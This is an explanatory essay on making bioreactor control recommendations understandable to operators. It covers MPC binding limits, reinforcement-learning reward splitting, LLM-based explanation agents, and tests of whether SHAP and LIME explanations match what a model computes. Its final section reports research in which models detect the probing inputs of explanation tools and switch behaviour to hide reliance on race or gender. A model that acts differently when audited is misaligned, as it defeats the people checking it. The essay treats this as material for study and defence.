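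The forecast is the easiest reason to display. In the one-step case, a screen could show lactate reaching 4.0 g/L tomorrow at 40 mL/h and 3.5 g/L at 30 mL/h. *ExAMPC* (2025), from a team that includes Siemens researchers, calls linear MPC inherently explainable because engineers can analyse its predictions precisely. It adds that this clarity decreases when the process is more complicated than the linear model, as a living culture usually is.

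A limit "binds" when the chosen plan reaches it. The lactate limit binds at 30 mL/h, while a limit on the liquid level in a half-full vessel does not. An MPC system may have dozens of limits, and an operator needs to see only the few that bind.

Sensitivity measures how much the controller's recommendation would change if a binding limit were slightly looser. Raising the lactate limit by 0.1 g/L would allow 2 mL/h more feed, because 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2. The operator can use the same figure to work out how a measurement error would affect the recommendation. If today's lactate reading is 0.2 g/L too high, the controller should have chosen 34 mL/h, which may be a good reason to take another sample before acting.

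Optimisation software already reports a related number for each limit, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) multiplier, which is the rate at which the total cost falls as the limit loosens. Suppose the controller's cost is (u − 40)², so that it pays more the further it strays from 40 mL/h. At 30 mL/h the cost is 100. The multiplier λ satisfies

2 × (40 − 30) = 0.05λ

which gives λ = 400 per g/L. An extra 0.1 g/L should then save about 40. The true saving is 36, because the feed rises to 32 mL/h and the cost falls to 64. The multiplier is a slope, accurate only for small changes, and it drops to zero once the limit reaches 4.0 g/L and no longer binds. "400 per g/L" would mean nothing to an operator, so a display should convert it into feed.

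In linear programs, engineers call the multiplier a shadow price. Many large industrial controllers solve a linear program to find the most profitable operating point, then use MPC to move the plant there. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, point out that although such a program is a white box, engineers often struggle to understand abnormal behaviour in controllers with tens to hundreds of variables. Siang and O'Connor turn the shadow prices into attributions that show which adjustable variables are paired with which controlled ones.

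An operator may also want to know why the controller did not recommend the action she prefers. The software can impose her choice and solve the problem again. Feeding 36 mL/h, for example, would bring lactate to 3.8 g/L, 0.3 over the limit. At 25 mL/h, lactate would reach only 3.25 g/L, but the objective that the controller minimizes would rise from 100 to 225. The screen should word these two answers differently, because 36 mL/h breaks a rule while 25 mL/h only serves the controller's goal less well. The operator may know something about the culture that makes 25 mL/h the better choice.

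In a plan that covers several days, the software should fix only today's feed at the operator's choice and let the later days adjust. Keeping the rest of the old plan would make that choice look worse than it is. Computing each new plan also takes time. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) explains students' degree plans and project schedules without solving again, by computing a graph of how the limits relate to one another. For the project schedules, this was much faster than solving hard instances of the problem.

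### Finding the limit responsible

Naagarajan and colleagues' software tests whether a limit caused an action by removing the limit and solving the control problem again. If the action changes, the limit counts as a cause. In the one-step case, removing the lactate limit raises the feed rate from 30 to 40 mL/h, so the limit counts as a cause of the lower feed rate.

The test can fail when two limits bind together. Suppose the feed pump also has a maximum of 30 mL/h. Removing either the lactate limit or the pump limit alone leaves the feed at 30, because the other still holds it there. Neither limit passes the test, although together they explain the whole cut. The multipliers don't show which limit is responsible either, since any pair of values that satisfies 0.05λ₁ + λ₂ = 20 is a valid solution. The software would have to remove both limits at once to find the cause. Naagarajan and colleagues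 list non-unique multipliers as one of the known ways their method fails.

Many controllers also have soft limits, which a plan may exceed by incurring a penalty. A soft limit has no multiplier of its own because its penalty is part of the objective. Naagarajan and colleagues handled the comfort limits in their greenhouse by removing one penalty at a time and solving the problem again, which usually took two or three attempts.

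Even with hard limits, someone has to choose a cut-off above which a multiplier means the limit is binding, because numerical solvers return tiny values where theory gives zero. The team's cut-offs ranged from 10⁻⁶ for temperature in a building to 10⁻⁸ for pressure in a chemical process. With well-chosen cut-offs, the software identified binding limits correctly 96–98% of the time.

The full system combines these calculations with a hand-built map of physical causes and a statistical search of past records for delayed effects. It checks five possible reasons in a fixed order, from a binding safety limit down to a match with past behaviour, and reports the first with support. On one cold morning, the greenhouse heating came on at 05:30. LIME's explanation was that the inside and outside temperatures were low. The full system's explanation was that without heating, the greenhouse would fall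 to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below its minimum of 18 °C.

The team scored each explanation by how closely it agreed with a human-written answer, with 1 as the best score. On the simulated greenhouse, the combined system scored 0.478, LIME 0.311 and SHAP 0.304. On the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant, the combined system scored 0.406, LIME 0.356 and SHAP 0.308. LIME and SHAP received only current readings, so they were bound to do badly at naming limits and forecasts. The combined system's score on the chemical plant rose to 0.880 after the team reset the cut-offs using data from that process. A plant that installs such a system without local tuning could therefore get poor explanations even though the method is sound.

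Experts gave the combined system's explanations middling scores. Across 155 ratings, the averages out of 5 were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness, and the experts agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Naagarajan and colleagues leave studies with working operators to future research.

### Attribution applied to MPC

Other researchers have kept attribution and tried to adapt it to MPC. In *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024) simulated a stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat. A linear MPC system adjusted the coolant temperature to keep the concentration of unreacted material steady. They recorded the controller's behaviour under many disturbances, trained machine-learning models to imitate it, and computed SHAP values for a neural-network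 copy.

In the test, the concentration of the incoming feed changed gradually and then settled at a new level. Its SHAP value became strongly negative and stayed there, which helps explain why the coolant temperature never returned to its old value. The concentration in the tank made a smaller contribution, which returned to zero once the controller restored the set point. Feed temperature did not change and contributed nothing. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the results agree with an operator's understanding of the process, but they did not test this with operators. The test also had only one disturbance, so the right answer was obvious in advance, and the paper doesn't describe any limit as binding.

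A learned copy can also differ from the controller. In *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024) acknowledge that training a copy may lose critical information, and propose applying the attribution method to the MPC system itself. The software would alter the controller's inputs, let the real controller calculate its action each time, and divide the change in the action among the inputs. In their conference abstract, they announce demonstrations on a stirred tank and the Tennessee Eastman process but give no results, and they do not seem to have published any since.

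Using the real controller would remove the copying error but take more computing time. Each combination of inputs would need its own optimisation. With 14 inputs, the number of variables in Amgen's case, this would take over four and a half hours at one second per optimisation. The result would still be a list of inputs, with the same problems seen with the lactate limit.

Such a list could help when the reason lies outside the operator's view. *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) describes an operator who runs the upstream part of a plant while MPC responds to variables further downstream. The operator may mistake a correct move for a malfunction and switch to manual control. Naming the downstream variable would show the operator where to look, and adding the limit it is approaching would further explain the move.

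Some controllers do not come with a written optimisation problem. *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (2025) describes a method that uses a controller's behaviour near one operating point to infer a cost function that would produce it. Such a method might show that a feed controller behaves as though lactate matters much more than growth. The inferred cost function summarises the controller's behaviour, and the controller need not contain anything like it.

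### Splitting the expected reward

A reinforcement-learning policy usually learns its goals and limits during training. It does not solve a new optimization problem when it recommends a feed rate, so there is no binding limit to look up. An engineer can instead examine the reward expected after the action. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines the Q-value as the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted.

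Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, split this total by goal and by time:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ Σ_k Σ_t γᵗ r_{t,k} | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π ]

Here r_{t,k} is the reward from goal k at time t, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, E is the average over possible futures, and π is the policy that chooses all the later actions. Adding up every term gives the original Q-value. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, classes reward splitting as a method for explaining a single action rather than a whole policy or a sequence of events.

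A small invented example shows what the split adds. A policy recommends 30 mL/h of feed instead of 40. Its designers reward product and penalise lactate, and the discount is 0.9 per day. The entries are already discounted:

| Feed and goal | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mL/h, product | 5.00 | 4.50 | 2.43 | 11.93 |
| 40 mL/h, lactate | −1.00 | −2.70 | −4.05 | −7.75 |
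| 30 mL/h, product | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 10.84 |
| 30 mL/h, lactate | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −2.71 |

The totals are 4.18 for 40 mL/h and 8.13 for 30 mL/h, which only shows that 30 is better. Splitting the difference by goal shows that the lower feed loses 1.09 of product reward but avoids 5.04 of lactate penalty. Splitting it by day shows that the lower feed is worse by 1.00 on day 8 but better by 0.90 on day 9 and by 4.05 on day 10. The operator can see that the cut will look like a mistake tomorrow but should give a better total by day 10, and she knows which measurement to watch until then.

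How much the split explains depends on how the designers defined the reward. If they rewarded only final titer, the table would have a single entry per feed rate, because there would be only one goal and one date. The size of each entry also depends on weights that the designers chose, so a lactate entry of −4.05 is not a forecast of lactate, and the display should show the predicted concentration next to it.

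### Alternative actions in a simulator

The entries in such a table can come from rollouts. The software starts a simulator in the current state, applies the recommended action, lets the policy control the rest of the run, and records the results. It then does the same with the operator's preferred action. Comparing the two runs shows what the recommended action gains over the operator's, much as a second solution does for MPC. The operator can look at lactate and titer directly and ignore the rewards.

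Kim and colleagues chose simulation because it works on a finished policy without retraining, but they acknowledge that a plant may not have a suitable simulator. A plant that has one still needs to start it in the right state. A culture has many properties that nobody measures during a run, such as the cells' internal stores, and the simulator needs a starting value for each one that it includes.

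The simulator's predictions must also be accurate several days ahead. If the policy learned in the same simulator, the rollout repeats any errors from training. Suppose the simulator adds 0.05 g/L of lactate for each mL/h of feed, as in the one-step case, but the real cells add only 0.03. Feeding 40 mL/h would then lead to 3.2 g/L of lactate, safely under the limit. But the policy cuts the feed, and a rollout at 40 mL/h predicts 4.0 g/L, which appears to justify the cut. MPC's second solution can have the same error because it uses the same process model as the first. The process engineer can look for such errors by comparing old forecasts with what the cultures later did, but the operator cannot do this during a shift.

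### A yeast controller with memory

These difficulties increase when a policy relies on past observations. *Staged integration of Recurrent Soft Actor-Critic for bioreactor control* (Petrovskyi and Martyn, April 2025) describes such a controller for a simulated fed-batch culture of baker's yeast. The controller adjusted the sugar concentration of the feed to hold the yeast at 7.5 g/L. It received noisy readings of the yeast concentration but no measurements of the sugar in the vessel. To compensate, its policy included a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a set of numbers forward from each reading to the next.

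In 1,000 test runs, the controller with memory missed the target by 1.12 g/L on average, including the time it took to recover from random starting states. A version without memory that received sugar measurements missed by 0.93 g/L. Both errors varied by about 0.5 g/L from run to run, so memory made up for much of the missing measurement. Petrovskyi and Martyn also trained the controller on two simplified simulators before moving it to the main one, which stood in for the real culture. Most of the simplified simulators' parameters were off by roughly 10%, and one was off by 40%. Even so, the pretrained controller reached a steady level of reward after 6 simulated hours, compared with 14 for one without pretraining. The study did not attempt to explain the controller's actions.

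Two cultures could both have a yeast reading of 7.5 g/L while one has plenty of sugar left and the other has almost none. A good controller should treat them differently, but this one could tell them apart only by its earlier readings. A chart of current readings would show the same bar for both. A chart of past readings might highlight "yeast concentration four hours ago", when the useful reason would be "sugar is nearly gone". The network may have formed something like an estimate of sugar, but its memory consists of numbers without names or units, and none of them has to represent sugar alone.

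Rollouts are also harder, because the simulator needs a starting value for the unmeasured sugar and the policy must start with the memory it had built up by that point in the run. If the software resets the memory, it will simulate a different policy from the one that made the recommendation. A design that first estimates sugar and then acts on the estimate would be easier to explain, because the operator could check the estimate against a sample.

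### TalkToAgent

Operators can't be expected to know which of these methods answers their question. *TalkToAgent* lets a user ask in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University and Purdue University built it from five language-model agents, which all used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default. The coordinator reads the question and chooses a tool and its settings. The explainer describes the resulting charts in words. When a question needs new code, the coder writes it, the evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and the debugger reads any error messages and suggests a fix to the coder.

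The system answers three kinds of question. If the user asks which readings mattered most, it runs a version of SHAP for neural networks. If the user asks what the policy is trying to achieve, the coder first rewrites the reward function to return each part separately. The system then splits the expected reward by goal and time. If the user asks "what if" or "why not", it simulates an alternative and compares the results.

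A user can specify the alternative by action, behaviour or policy. An action-based question fixes a value for a period, such as holding one pump at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds. A policy-based question replaces the controller with a simple rule, such as switching a pump between high and low, and the coder has to write that rule as a program. A behaviour-based question uses a word such as "conservative" or "aggressive", which the coordinator converts into a number α:

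new action now = previous new action + α × (original action now − previous new action)

Values of α between 0 and 1 make the changes more gradual, and values above 1 exaggerate them. In the running case, the system recommends cutting the feed from 40 to 26 mL/h. A "conservative" version with α = 0.3 would feed 35.8 mL/h at the first step and 32.9 at the next. An operator worried about overfeeding might use "conservative" to mean less feed, but this version would give more than the system recommended. The answer should therefore state the simulated feed rates.

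Kim and colleagues tested the system on a simulation of four connected water tanks, a standard problem in control engineering. Two pumps supply the tanks, and water drains from the two upper tanks into the two lower ones. The policy had to hold the lower tanks at target levels that changed during the run. Each pump affects both lower tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other. The reward penalised the squared error in each lower tank's level and, less heavily, abrupt changes to the pumps. Unlike the yeast controller, the policy received every tank's level as input, so it needed no memory.

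The team put 90 questions to the coordinator and repeated the test ten times. The paper's text reports that it matched questions to tools with 96.7% accuracy, but the results table gives 97.5% with worked examples in the prompt and 96.6% without. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors involved behaviour questions such as "keep the same action", which another tool could also have answered. After this matching step, GPT-4.1 extracted the right settings every time. These are good results for selecting tools from plain-English questions, but they don't measure whether the explanations were correct.

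Writing new policies was less reliable. The team made ten requests, repeated the exercise seven times, and counted a failure when the system produced no valid program within ten attempts. They plot the failures without stating a rate, and report that the debugger significantly reduced both failures and attempts. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error, especially mismatched lists of numbers. The evaluator also caught programs that ran smoothly but did the wrong thing, including one that failed to hold a pump at its maximum whenever a tank was low. The evaluator is also a language model, so an error it missed would probably have counted as a success.

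Kim and colleagues themselves judged the explanations, and they report no test with operators or other users. One of their examples shows why an outside check would have been useful. After a change of target, the level in tank 1 briefly moved the wrong way before recovering, and the sample question was whether doing the opposite with the pumps would prevent this. According to the paper's main text, the opposite action did prevent the wrong-way movement in tank 1, but it worsened the one in tank 2 and overall control. In the supplement, the sample answer is that the opposite action amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks. This answer is right that the alternative was worse overall, but it omits that the alternative would have prevented the movement the user asked about.

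### Language models as narrators

A language model can explain a recommendation by describing the controller's computed results or by coming up with its own reasons. In the one-step case, a model given the results could write: "Feed is held at 30 mL/h because 40 would take lactate to 4.0 g/L tomorrow, above the limit of 3.5." Every number in that sentence comes from the controller, and the operator can check it. Given only the recommendation and today's readings, a model might write that lactate is stressing the cells and that less feed will let them recover. Textbooks would support that explanation, and it may be true of the culture, but the controller's calculation doesn't include stress.

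This is hard to detect in familiar problems, because a language model may have read about them in training. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues raise the question for failures of reinforcement-learning agents in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* They vary the prompt, the language model and the task description to see how the explanations change. A plant could run a similar check by giving the narrator an altered result, such as a forecast in which more feed lowers lactate. If the narrator still attributes high lactate to high feed, it is drawing on general knowledge.

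Recent work supports giving the language model computed reasons to report. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, from October 2026, describes language models as still prone to incorrect and uninformative explanations. The explanations became significantly more complete and readable when the model received the graph of reasons from the optimisation problem. They are intended for students choosing courses, and a study of whether they help those students is still to come.

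Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, also compute the reasons for a controller's actions before a language-model interface presents them to the user. Their method approximates the controller with IF–THEN rules and scores for each input. They tested it on a balancing pendulum and a small robot avoiding obstacles, with simulated users instead of people. Because the language model works from the rules, its text can describe them accurately but still be wrong about the controller wherever the approximation is poor.

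An explanation can name the wrong causes even when it is written from computed evidence. Naagarajan and colleagues gave the same evidence on 67 greenhouse decisions to a fixed text template and to four language-model set-ups, then compared the causes each explanation named with those chosen by experts. The template's first cause was right 71% of the time, compared with 90% for the best set-up, which used GPT-4o. But among the first three causes, 89% of the template's were right and only 61% of GPT-4o's. The team concludes that the language models improve the wording without altering the reasoning, citing a ranking score that varied little. But if the models had only reworded the evidence, they would have named the same causes as the template.

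The language models also took two to seven seconds per explanation, while the template took almost no time. For a feed cut with one binding limit, a fixed sentence with blanks for the feed rate, the forecast and the limit would give the operator the information she needs, and plant staff could check the wording before anyone relied on it.

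## Does the explanation match what the model computed?

When a display shows explanations generated by SHAP or LIME, someone still has to check that they match what the model computed, and knowledge of the bioprocess isn't enough to do that.

In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to explain a neural network that detects faults in the Tennessee Eastman process. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the case. Using their knowledge of the plant, they found that the two methods mostly picked the same variables and that SHAP was sometimes closer to the root cause. Naming the root cause helps an engineer find the fault, but it may not match what the network computed. If the network recognised a stuck valve by the temperature rise that followed,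 an explanation that named the valve would be less faithful than one that named the temperature.

How an explanation looks is also a poor guide to whether it matches what the model computed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a network's output. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from some of these methods. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gathered over 2,100 responses and found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how well it helped them anticipate the model's output on an altered input.

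### Two inputs that move together

Suppose the system computes the change in feed, in mL/h, from lactate alone:

f(L) = −3(L − 1)

At 3 g/L of lactate, the system recommends a cut of 6 mL/h. It also receives osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the broth, but does not use it. At this plant, osmolality moves exactly with lactate. It is 300 mOsm/kg when lactate is at its usual 1 g/L, and 340 mOsm/kg when lactate is 3 g/L.

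Calculating Shapley values requires a model output for each set of known inputs, so the software has to fill in the unknown ones. Interventional Shapley values use typical readings, whether or not these fit the known ones, while conditional Shapley values use readings that normally accompany the known ones.

| Known inputs | Interventional output (mL/h) | Conditional output (mL/h) |
|---|---|---|
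| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Lactate only | −6 | −6 |
| Osmolality only | 0 | −6 |
| Both | −6 | −6 |

The columns differ only in the row where osmolality alone is known to be 340, because the conditional version infers from that value that lactate must be 3 g/L. Averaged over the two possible orders, the interventional shares are −6 for lactate and 0 for osmolality, and the conditional shares are −3 each.

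Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both answers are legitimate. Interventional values are faithful to the model, since only inputs that the model uses can have nonzero values, while conditional values are faithful to the data, in which high osmolality predicts a feed cut. An operator who mistakes one for the other can make bad decisions. If she sees the conditional value "osmolality −3", she might take some salt out of the feed to shrink the cut, but the rule would still recommend the same 6 mL/h. She might also dismiss the advice because she knows that the osmolality probe is broken, although the probe has no effect on the advice.

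Chen and colleagues compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on a model of loan defaults. They reset each applicant's features to the average, in the order given by each set of values, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster in the interventional order, because some of the changes in the conditional order were to features with little effect on the model.

Interventional values also have a drawback, because computing them can mean running the model on unrealistic inputs. To fill in the table, the software ran the rule with lactate at 1 g/L and osmolality at 340, a culture this plant could never produce. That does no harm here because the rule ignores osmolality. But a neural network trained on real runs has no data on such cultures, so its output for them is close to a guess, and that output affects the bars. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots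 an example with two correlated inputs, in which many of the points where the software evaluates the model lie well outside the training data.

Conditional Shapley values avoid input combinations that could not occur in a real culture, but they need a second model of how the inputs relate, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. A plant with a few dozen past batches will struggle to fit that second model for 14 variables.

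Specialists have not agreed on which Shapley values to use by default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional ones for risk management because interventional values rely on impossible points. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that evaluates the model only on realistic combinations of inputs. This helps when inputs are loosely related. When each input determines the other, an osmolality of 340 can realistically occur only with 3 g/L of lactate, so the shares return to −3 each. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025) made a similar fix for a chip factory, where ordinary Shapley values had relied on production routes that no wafer would follow.

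For a feed recommendation, interventional Shapley values are the better default because the operator wants to know why the system gave that advice. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the model's own effect from the effect of dependence between inputs, which would allow a display such as "lactate −6; osmolality is also high but not used".

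### Replacing the top-ranked inputs

The most direct way to test an attribution is to change the inputs it ranks and see how the output responds. In a deletion test, the software replaces the top-ranked input with a neutral value, runs the model again, and continues down the ranking. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change faster than when inputs are replaced in random order. An insertion test starts from a neutral case and restores today's readings in ranked order, and the output should recover quickly. Under the lactate rule, replacing lactate removes the whole cut and replacing osmolality changes nothing, so the interventional ranking does better on the deletion test.

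Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, ran both tests on industrial time series, though from simulated jet engines. Their networks read 30 cycles of sensor data and predicted how many cycles an engine had left. Three methods ranked every sensor reading at every cycle: Integrated Gradients; occlusion, which blanks out small patches and records the change; and attention, the weights by which one type of network emphasises some moments over others. The results are averages over 40 engines, after replacing or restoring the top 20% of readings:

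| Method | Shift after deletion (cycles) | Remaining gap after insertion (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 | 11.7 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 | 10.7 |
| Attention | 12.6 | 39.1 |

Attention did badly on both tests. But it came from a different network than the other two methods, which may account for part of the gap. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage because it ranks readings by blanking them out, which is also how the test works. When Nguyen and colleagues moved to engines with six operating conditions, occlusion shifted the prediction by 61 and 52 cycles on the two datasets, compared with 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients.

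Explanations can be accurate on average but wrong in individual cases. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared attribution rankings with random order on 30 series and found them clearly better overall. In the deletion test, though, the spread between series was about as large as the average effect. An operator needs the explanation in front of her to be right, so a plant should check the runs where the explanations test worst as well as the average across runs.

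The choice of replacement values also affects the score. Setting lactate to 1 g/L while osmolality stays at 340 describes an impossible culture, and the output may change for that reason. Changing both together keeps the culture realistic, but the cut then disappears whichever of the two ranks first, so the test can't distinguish an explanation that ranks lactate first from one that ranks osmolality first. *GRAIL* (2026) addresses this by scoring each method twice, once with neutral replacements and once with realistic regenerated ones, on data that include two sets of industrial sensor readings.

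*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a single score for each reading can't show when a time series model is responding to how one variable affects another later on. If a model cuts the feed because lactate kept rising after an earlier cut, separate scores for feed and lactate won't show that reason, even if they pass a deletion test.

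### Scrambling the model

If an explanation describes what a model learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back, and recomputing the explanations at each stage. Plain gradients changed, but the output of a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

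Integrated Gradients pictures still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores lost their relation to the original signs almost immediately. Someone checking the pictures by eye would have missed the change in signs. On a bioreactor display, a flipped sign would make a reason to cut the feed look like a reason to raise it.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels. This version also works for random forests, which have no weights to scramble. A plant could shuffle the recorded feed changes among cultures and train a copy of its model on the shuffled data. If the chart for today's culture still showed lactate −8 and glucose −6, the explanation would reflect the readings,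 not the model.

Passing a sanity check is weak evidence, because a method that drew random bars would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method fails depends on the task and the data. Guided Backpropagation passed on the paper's redesigned tasks.

### Local fit

An engineer can check a LIME explanation by measuring how far the surrogate, its straight-line approximation, is from the model's outputs. For the two-input feed rule, we can fit the line to the four altered copies of the day 7 readings, with values 0.5 g/L either side of the originals. The line is then off by 0.25 mL/h for each copy, which hardly matters for a cut of 14 mL/h. With copies 2 g/L either side, the slopes stay the same but the error grows to 4 mL/h. A fit score is therefore useful only alongside the range over which the software measured it.

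A surrogate can fit closely and still use the wrong input. On real runs from the plant where osmolality follows lactate, the line −0.15(O − 300), where O is osmolality, reproduces the lactate rule perfectly. Testing on altered copies of those runs, with lactate and osmolality changed separately, would reveal the mistake, but the copies would describe impossible cultures.

### Sensor noise and retraining

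Operators can't use an explanation that changes with every small fluctuation in a sensor reading. To test for this, the software adds a little noise to the readings, recomputes the explanation and compares the rankings. Nguyen and colleagues added noise equal to 5% of each sensor's normal variation and got a rank correlation of about 0.98 for all three methods, where 1 means an identical order. Attention scored as high as the others, despite doing very badly on deletion. The noise test doesn't show whether an explanation matches what the model computed, since a display that always read "lactate is high" would score 1.

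They chose the 5% by convention, but a plant can use the measured error of its own sensors instead. In the running case, a glucose error of 0.5 g/L, close to that of the soft sensor at AstraZeneca, would change glucose's share from −6 to −4.5 or −7.5 mL/h, so lactate would remain the larger reason. If the glucose reading were 1 g/L higher, the two would tie at −9 mL/h.

The explanations changed when Nguyen and colleagues retrained the same network from another random start. The rank correlation between old and new explanations was only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion.

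The lactate rule shows how this can happen without any fault in the method. The rule −0.15(O − 300) gives the same feed change in every culture at that plant, so training could produce either rule. If retraining replaced the lactate rule with this one, the interventional explanation would change from "lactate −6" to "osmolality −6", and it would be faithful both times. Conditional values would assign −3 to both lactate and osmolality before and after retraining, which would hide the change in the model.

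In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) formalize this problem by proving that no ranking of correlated inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning it ranks every pair. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, but the central argument is short and they checked it with proof software. The average describes a group of models, though, so it can misdescribe the one advising the operator unless the plant also averages the models' recommendations.

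Explanations vary even more between different kinds of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets, and 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features. If a plant replaces a random forest with a linear model, its operators will probably see different reasons for the same recommendations.

### Simulators with a known driver

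In a simulator, an engineer can set the cause of a drop in titer and check the explanation against it, which isn't possible in a real culture because nobody knows the exact cause. IndPenSim simulates penicillin production by a mould in a 100,000-litre fed-batch vessel. According to *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (2025), IndPenSim's developers validated it against historical data from an industrial process. It covers oxygen, viscosity, temperature, pH, carbon dioxide and nitrogen, and its public data include simulated Raman spectra.

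Other groups have used the simulation to build tests and training environments. *LLM-Guided Task-Semantic Field Factorization for Industrial Process Forecasting* (2026) trains on batches that follow a recipe and tests mostly on batches under operator control, advanced control or fault conditions. The same split would show whether explanations still match the model's computation when the plant runs differently from the training batches. *SMPL* (2022) turns the simulation into a training environment for controllers, where an engineer could also test explanations of control actions. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) tests a penicillin soft sensor with noise, missing channels and injected faults, but notes that its scenarios leave out long periods of sensor fouling, rare mechanical faults and upstream feed excursions.

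A simulator can show what caused a fault in the process, but not which inputs the model used to detect it. *ABIGX* (2023) compared explanations with the known root variables of 14 faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, so it tested them against the process rather than the model. In IndPenSim, a nitrogen shortage might reduce penicillin while the soft sensor detects the drop from carbon dioxide. An explanation naming carbon dioxide would then be faithful to the model but scored as wrong, because the known cause is nitrogen.

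Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response from 40 of them, and trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did, because they gave credit to genes that the model had left out. That suits a biologist looking for causes, but judging faithfulness to the model by the number of genes recovered would favor the wrong method.

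To test faithfulness, the engineer also has to know which input drives the model's recommendations. She can replace the model with a written rule that uses only carbon dioxide, run it on simulated batches that keep the natural correlations between inputs, and check that the explanation attributes the recommendations entirely to carbon dioxide. An explanation method that fails on such a simple rule is unlikely to work on a neural network, and passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

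### Disagreement between methods

If two methods explain the same recommendation differently, an operator may reasonably suspect both. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanations disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. The team based six measures of disagreement on these concerns and used them to compare six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets of tables, text and images.

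For a neural network that used seven features to predict reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for text, where most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they would choose between conflicting explanations, and 86% of the answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or to not knowing.

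These results show that picking a method by habit is unsafe, but not that any of the methods is wrong. The Shapley shares and local slopes for the running case differ because they measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to differences in how methods fill in missing inputs and treat interactions, and searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree. In the Tennessee Eastman study, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly picked the same variables, so methods may disagree less on some process data.

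*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it. Operators would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but the methods could share an error, so a plant would still need to run the deletion test on the new model.

### Models built to mislead

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest supplier could hide what a model does. LIME and SHAP often rely on altered copies that look unlike real data, and the researchers built classifiers that detected the difference. These classifiers used only race or gender to decide real cases but switched to a harmless feature for the altered copies.

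The tests used data about reoffending, crime rates and credit. When the disguise used one harmless feature, LIME ranked it as the most important in 100%, 100% and 91% of the test cases. SHAP did so less often overall, in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases. With two harmless features, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on the reoffending data and 71% on the crime data. The models disguised against SHAP also matched the original biased decisions on only 75–91% of real cases.

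A supplier of feed-control software has less to gain from such a trick than a lender does, but the same weakness can arise by accident. Training does not constrain how a model responds to impossible cultures, so an explanation built from those responses may describe behaviour that never affects a real run.

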